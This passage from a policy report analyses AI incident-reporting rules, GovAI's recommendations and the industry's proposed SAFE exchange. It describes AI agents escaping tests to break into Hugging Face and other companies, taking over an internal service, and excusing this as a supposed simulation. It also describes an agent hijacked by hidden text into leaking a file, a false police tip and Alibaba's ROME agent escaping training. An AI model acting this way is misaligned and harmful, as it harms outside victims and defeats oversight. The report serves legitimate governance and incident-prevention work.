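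### What victims can expect

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the federal guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". This is partly unfair. One of the ten practices covers coordination with affected parties, and another tells developers to create channels through which outsiders, such as a small company that finds a strange agent on its server, can report an incident.

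The complaint is right about what victims can demand. The guidance is for developers and gives victims no right to a warning, the agent's records or compensation. SB 53 doesn't fill the gap, because its ordinary reports go to Cal OES and it imposes no general duty to tell victims. If Anthropic had kept quiet in July, its victims might never have known to check their systems.

A duty to notify victims would be easier to justify than most other reporting duties. The developer usually knows more than the victim, a short notice takes little effort to send, and the victim can act on it at once. State laws on personal data breaches already require such notices.

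### Proposals to repair the laws

GovAI makes seven recommendations for American states and the European Union. Each has a plausible link to the events of 2026 and would be difficult to implement in some way.

| GovAI recommendation | What it might have changed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Include near misses | OpenAI might have reported the warnings of May and June | The number of reports |
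| Include training, testing and internal use | The takeover of 5 July could have been reportable | Developers may test less |
| Require independent investigations of serious events | Investigators could have examined OpenAI's own response | Finding qualified people whom companies will trust |
| Make agents easier to trace | Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI sooner | Escaped agents can use stolen accounts |
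| Specify which data developers must keep | Investigators could have looked further back | Cost and privacy |
| Pilot safe harbours | Companies might have come forward earlier | Victims could lose evidence |
| Require plans for repairs, follow up and share lessons | Other developers could have checked their tests sooner | Officials need the staff and expertise |

Arnold and Llerena think developers should instead report information likely to change how the government or the public understands the risks. An event could qualify because it was unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in a dangerous field or exposed a safety or security failure. Deception or loss of control would be enough for a report, but neither would be necessary.

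This would cover the Hugging Face breach on all three grounds. But "unexpected" is vague, and a developer could claim to have expected almost anything. Arnold and Llerena propose letting an agency refine the list through rules as people learn which events matter. They also want that agency to have investigative powers, since officials often won't know what to ask until after a serious incident.

Receiving too many reports is a real risk. Johnson writes that many researchers at leading AI companies think hundreds or thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. If each one needed its own form, Cal OES could spend its time on a thousand reports of the same configuration mistake. Hospital staff often don't report near misses, and AI engineers might not either.

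A lower threshold could cover more incidents without requiring a form for each one. Arnold and Llerena suggest regular summaries for most incidents and quick notice only for the most severe, with a fuller account once the company has dealt with the problem. California already has a suitable channel, because large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The legislature could require the same summary to include control incidents and near misses, grouped by cause. A developer with 500 escapes through one open connection would then describe the connection once and report the number of escapes.

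An incident in which an agent enters somebody else's system without permission should be treated as more urgent. There is an outside victim, the event is fairly easy to define, and the developer does not need to decide whether the agent was deceptive. A short notice to both the state and the victim within a few days would be a reasonable minimum.

The risk that reporting rules will discourage testing is harder to deal with. A company that runs demanding tests will find more bad behaviour than one that runs easy tests. If every discovery brings a report, a news story and perhaps a lawsuit, the careful company looks worse.

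SB 53's summaries of internal risk have the same flaw. A developer must summarise "any" assessment it makes, which gives it a reason to make fewer. Arnold and Llerena conclude that a reporting duty needs minimum standards for assessments. They also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that finding a problem does not automatically lead to punishment. The compulsory monitoring that OpenAI has requested would also help, whatever OpenAI's motives, because developers could no longer avoid reports by choosing not to look.

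GovAI's safe harbour would help as well, but it should be narrow. California keeps incident reports out of public records, but SB 53 lets the attorney general, who enforces the law, handle them, so a developer may fear that its report will be used against it. The state could promise not to use an honest report filed promptly as evidence for a penalty, while leaving victims free to sue. The safe harbour should not protect a developer that ignored earlier warnings, because that would reward the conduct the law is meant to prevent.

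Even if the threshold is well chosen, others can learn from a report only if state officials can share what it contains. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of information from assessments of internal use, because the federal government may be better placed to act on it. They also want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies directly. California's annual summary is too slow for such warnings, because a configuration mistake reported in February might not appear in it until the following January. The legislature could give Cal OES explicit power to send an anonymised warning to every frontier developer and testing company as soon as it understands the fault.

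## SAFE: the industry's proposed exchange for agent incidents

On 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a group of technology companies proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for incidents of this kind. SAFE would be a true shared learning mechanism, because it would collect incidents from many organisations, analyse them and pass on the lessons. But it is only a draft, nobody appears to have adopted it, and there is no way to file a report.

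### The companies behind it and the missing developers

SAFE comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chipmaker NVIDIA launched in late July to develop open tools for securing AI systems. Evertiq's *Nvidia leder ny global säkerhetsallians för AI* (2026) lists Microsoft, SpaceX, Adobe and Siemens among more than 30 founding companies. The alliance proposed SAFE a week after its launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Amazon joined the alliance that day, and NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* also names Visa as a new member.

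Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat led the drafting of SAFE. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, published the draft as a request for comments, so anyone could criticise it or suggest changes. Hugging Face had announced a break-in to its own systems less than three weeks earlier.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent from the launch, according to Cawley (2026) in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*. Their agents carried out most of the known break-ins of 2026, so they had the most to report. A week later, Cybersecurity Dive noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were still not members.

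It isn't clear why they stayed out, but one reason may be that the alliance also opposes restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chris Wright, Red Hat's chief technology officer, presents SAFE alongside an argument against such restrictions. He points out that proprietary models caused the Hugging Face breach and that open-weight models helped to resolve it. A company that sells access to proprietary models might hesitate to report its failures to people who use such failures to argue for open-weight models. The draft's backers say that SAFE would treat open and proprietary systems alike.

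Membership of the alliance is also a poor measure of support for SAFE. Amazon contributed a toolkit for building agents, and Visa contributed software that scans for security flaws. Neither contribution commits the company to reporting its own incidents.

### What members would have to report

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* sets out the draft's reportable events. Members would agree to report an incident in which an AI system does any of the following:

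- accesses or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation;
- breaches confidential information;
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

None of these depends on how much harm the agent did, so SAFE would cover events that the laws do not. The EU's AI Act probably did not require OpenAI to report that its agents had hijacked the German website, but the unauthorised access would be enough to qualify for reporting under SAFE.

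The draft also covers hijacked agents. The building firm whose agent emailed a price file to an attacker would have to report a breach of confidential information, even though hidden text in a supplier's guide caused the agent to send the file. American federal guidance on control incidents excludes such cases.

Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A model's belief that it was in a simulation, the most common excuse in 2026, might explain an incident but would not remove the duty to report it. Google, for example, said that Gemini had mistaken three real websites for part of an exercise. Developers would also not need to make the judgement about deception that California's law requires before they report.

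The Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had instructed the company's agents to target Hugging Face, but that would make no difference under SAFE.

The third event on the list is weaker because it depends on the operator's suspicions, and a company that never looks at what its agents are doing will never suspect anything. The list also focuses on other people's systems, so it would not clearly cover the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own internal service on 5 July. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police might not be covered either, since the model used a form open to the public.

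Members would also report "certain" near misses, and the choice of which ones matters a great deal. A report of an open internet connection could help every other customer of the same testing company. But if members had to report every blocked login attempt, engineers would soon complain about the paperwork, as hospital nurses do.

### The flight recorder and the review

Members would have to preserve prompts, agent traces, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice-president, compared this evidence to an aircraft's flight recorder. In his comparison, the recorder is the harness, the software that gives a model tools and carries out its actions. Every action passes through the harness, so it can keep a fuller record than the model's own account.

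Large companies can already collect this sort of record. NVIDIA reports that Uber has a system that reconstructs an agent's activity from prompt to outcome and handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. Uber built the system to detect threats, but its records would also be useful after an accident.

Investigators may need more than a record of the agent itself. In a commentary for SC Media, two founders of AIUC, a company that insures AI agents, describe an agent that follows a malicious instruction on somebody else's web page. If the page changes or disappears, investigators can't see what the agent read. The founders recommend saving a copy of such material and recording whether earlier tests or monitors gave a warning and how staff responded.

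SAFE's review could use that second record. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) would have reviewers examine the whole system: models, safeguards, tools, runtime environments, monitoring, human operations and dependence on suppliers. This scope is much wider than that of the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, whose investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Reviewers could ask why on-call staff let the hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June. In the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, they would examine the testing company Irregular, which supplied all three.

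SAFE would have a wide scope on paper, but it could not compel a company to hand over its internal messages or let its staff speak freely.

After a review, SAFE would turn the lesson into something other companies could use. This could include reusable tests, detection rules, reference configurations and policies that software can apply automatically. For the open connection at Irregular, for example, SAFE could publish a small test that tries to reach the internet from inside a supposedly closed environment. A developer could run it before every evaluation and know within minutes whether it had the same fault, which is more useful than reading that a competitor had suffered a "misconfiguration". SAFE could also publish a rule that raises an alarm when an agent uses a password nobody gave it.

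The draft promises that no single vendor or part of the industry would control SAFE's findings. If SAFE kept that promise, a company could not veto a finding about its own agent. Accascina, the pilot who compared SAFE with aviation reporting in CircleID, wants a more precise rule. He would let the company correct errors and point out specific dangers, but not decide alone whether publication is safe. SAFE would publish the lessons by default, with narrow exceptions that expire and that somebody else can review. SAFE should adopt this rule, because a company can nearly always find a security reason to withhold something embarrassing.

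### The Hugging Face breach on SAFE's timetable

The table applies SAFE's deadlines to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's deadlines are assumed to run from Monday 20 July, when it linked its agents to the break-in, and Hugging Face's from the day it found the intrusion.

| Step | SAFE's deadline | Date due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tells Hugging Face | As soon as possible | From 20 July | 20 July |
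| OpenAI tells the owners of four other services | As soon as possible | Unknown, because the dates of discovery are unknown | Some notices still outstanding on 28 July |
| Hugging Face tells exposed customers | 72 hours after a credible exposure | Between 16 and 19 July | Public notice on 16 July; dates of any individual notices unknown |
| OpenAI sends SAFE a confidential report | Four business days | 24 July | SAFE did not exist |
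| OpenAI publishes a preliminary report | 30 days | 19 August | Short statement on 21 July; technical report on 26 August |
| OpenAI reports on its repairs | 90 days | 18 October | New safeguards described on 26 August; date of completion unknown |

OpenAI came close to meeting these deadlines without any scheme. Its statement of 21 July would probably have counted as the preliminary report, so only the notices to the other four services are in doubt. Other developers would not have learned much sooner under the scheme, because the confidential report was not due until three days after OpenAI's public statement. By then, Anthropic had searched its old tests and found three break-ins.

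SAFE would not have protected Hugging Face in July either, because the agents had finished there by 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew it had anything to report.

If SAFE had treated the 5 July takeover of OpenAI's internal service as a near miss, a report would have been due on Thursday 9 July, two days before the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. But OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, before that deadline. It could still have filed on time, and SAFE would have had no power to stop the tests.

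The better opportunity came in May, when OpenAI's agents used other people's Hugging Face accounts. This was unauthorised access to another organisation's system, so it would have been reportable however little damage it did. If OpenAI had recognised the main episode on the day it happened, 26 May, it would have had to tell Hugging Face promptly and send SAFE a report by 1 June. OpenAI has found no link between that episode and the July breach, but Hugging Face would have known for almost six weeks that OpenAI's agents sometimes accessed its platform without authorisation. When an unidentified AI agent broke in, OpenAI would have been an obvious company to call.

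Nobody outside OpenAI knows when it discovered the May episodes, and this date matters more than any of SAFE's deadlines. Neither SAFE nor California's 15-day limit can speed up discovery. Anthropic found its three break-ins on Friday 24 July, so under SAFE its confidential report would have been due on 30 July, the day it disclosed them publicly.

SAFE might have made the most difference in Google's case. If Google knew in May that Gemini had broken into three companies, SAFE would have received a report by early June, and the public might have had one by the end of June. Anthropic could then have searched its own tests weeks earlier, since both companies used Irregular. If Google found out only after Anthropic's disclosure, SAFE would have saved a few weeks at most. SAFE would have received reports only from companies that had joined.

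The deadline for the public report also has large exceptions. Axios says the report is due "when appropriate", and Cybersecurity Dive says it would be subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints". A company that expects a lawsuit could cite a legal constraint to delay its report for years. SAFE could limit such delays by publishing a list of overdue reports, with the reason for each delay but without the company's name.

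### The comparison with NASA

SAFE's backers say they modelled it on NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots, but the comparison is inexact even about aviation. The Linux Foundation writes that NASA's system was designed to analyse and respond to flight accidents, but the NTSB handles accidents and the flight recorders in Boitano's comparison.

SAFE therefore combines two roles that aviation gives to separate institutions. It would take confidential reports of near misses, as NASA does, and examine recorded evidence of serious failures, as the NTSB does. Combining them could work because a company's account of its agent is much more useful with the trace attached. But pilots talk freely to NASA partly because NASA will not investigate, whereas SAFE would investigate the companies that report to it. The NTSB gets its evidence because it has a legal right to it, which SAFE would lack.

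SAFE also has no formal safe harbour, whereas the FAA can waive the penalty for a pilot who files a report. An industry group also has no power to keep a company's report out of court.

The public report makes a lawsuit more likely. NASA never publishes a pilot's name, but a SAFE member would normally publish an account of its own failure within 30 days, so its role would usually not stay secret for long, even though the first report may be confidential. Publication could help victims and other developers, but it makes SAFE's offer to those who report much less attractive than NASA's, and SAFE's backers should stop presenting the two as equivalent.

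The remaining difference is who reports. A pilot who misheard a radio call can describe the mistake in an evening without asking permission. A company's report on a serious incident would need approval from its lawyers, its security team and probably its executives within four business days. SAFE invites independent researchers to take part, and they could report incidents that a developer has missed or kept quiet about. But SAFE has no legal power to protect engineers who report their own employer.

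Accascina's main objection is that SAFE has no public institution in the role that NASA plays. Governments could join only as "non-controlling observers", and he found no mention of an international public institution in the document. He compares this with the early internet. A process the American government began in 1998 produced ICANN, a private body that coordinates internet names and addresses, but by his account ICANN did not gain the international legitimacy its job required until 2016. He wants bodies such as the OECD and the UN's International Telecommunication Union to help define incidents and share the lessons with countries outside the alliance, but he would not give these bodies a veto or access to confidential reports.

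He is right that early choices tend to last. Once several companies have built their software around one list of incident types, they won't want to change it. But a seat for the OECD would not persuade OpenAI or Google to report, and without them SAFE would have few of the most serious cases to share. A trusted public recipient would help more if it came with some legal protection, which a government would have to provide.

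### What SAFE can offer a company

The backers respond to the lack of legal protection by saying that security companies already share threat information. "There's been very little pushback," Julien Soriano, NVIDIA's deputy chief information security officer, told Axios, adding that people "want to share".

That is true of information about attackers, but much less so of a company's own mistakes. The five companies that led the drafting also have less to fear than most. Cisco and CrowdStrike sell security products, Hugging Face was a victim, and no public evidence connects any of the five with an agent that broke out of a test in 2026. Their enthusiasm is a good sign that companies want to receive these reports, but much weaker evidence of whether OpenAI would have sent one on 9 July.

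In the comments under Accascina's article, Justin Flores asks what SAFE could offer in place of the pilots' immunity. He points to ROME, an AI agent that escaped during training at the Chinese company Alibaba. A cloud firewall caught it, but the team at first took it for an ordinary security incident. They identified their own agent only when they compared the firewall's timestamps with the agent's training records. The escape then appeared as an anecdote in a much longer research paper, and the media did not notice it for months.

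Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record where none exists. That benefit is modest, but the ROME case shows that it could be useful. Alibaba's researchers published the escape where no security team was likely to look, and they had no obvious place to send it. SAFE could collect many incidents like this, in which a company has little to lose by reporting but lacks a recipient.

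Companies would need a stronger reason to report more damaging incidents. The AIUC founders suggest anonymous reports, which would help a bank or a retailer more than a leading AI developer that outsiders could easily recognise. They also see a role for insurers, who learn from claims which weaknesses keep causing losses and can press their customers to fix them. AIUC would gain business from this, but insurers already help sustain the nuclear industry's exchange. They could make SAFE reports a condition of cover for companies that run agents. Large customers could put the same condition in their contracts with AI developers, which would reach companies that do not want to join the alliance.

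### Where the proposal stands

The alliance has changed since August, but SAFE has made no visible progress. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, reported on 2 September that the whole alliance had moved under the Linux Foundation, and the Linux Foundation (2026) formally announced the move on 14 September. Vaughan-Nichols had found it "a little troubling" that a single company largely directed the group. The move brings the alliance closer to the neutral governance promised in the draft, but it does not settle who would sit on SAFE's own board or read the confidential reports.

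In September the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as its current request for comments. By early December there was no public sign of a revised draft, a summary of the comments, a launch date or a company that had agreed to the reporting duties.

SAFE also now competes with government reporting schemes. In October three federal agencies set up voluntary channels for reporting control incidents and near misses, and the White House began designing its own reporting process. A developer willing to report an incident only once will probably choose the government, because it can affect the developer's business in many more ways than the alliance can. SAFE would still be useful to those the federal guidance largely leaves out, such as a building firm whose office agent is hijacked or a website owner who finds a stranger's agent on the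 server.

The alliance could test its process without waiting for OpenAI or Congress. Hugging Face helped write the draft and has already disclosed its July breach, so it could file the first report on that breach, using evidence from its own servers. The other drafters could then see whether the form captures what happened, how long the review takes and whether anyone outside Hugging Face can use the result.
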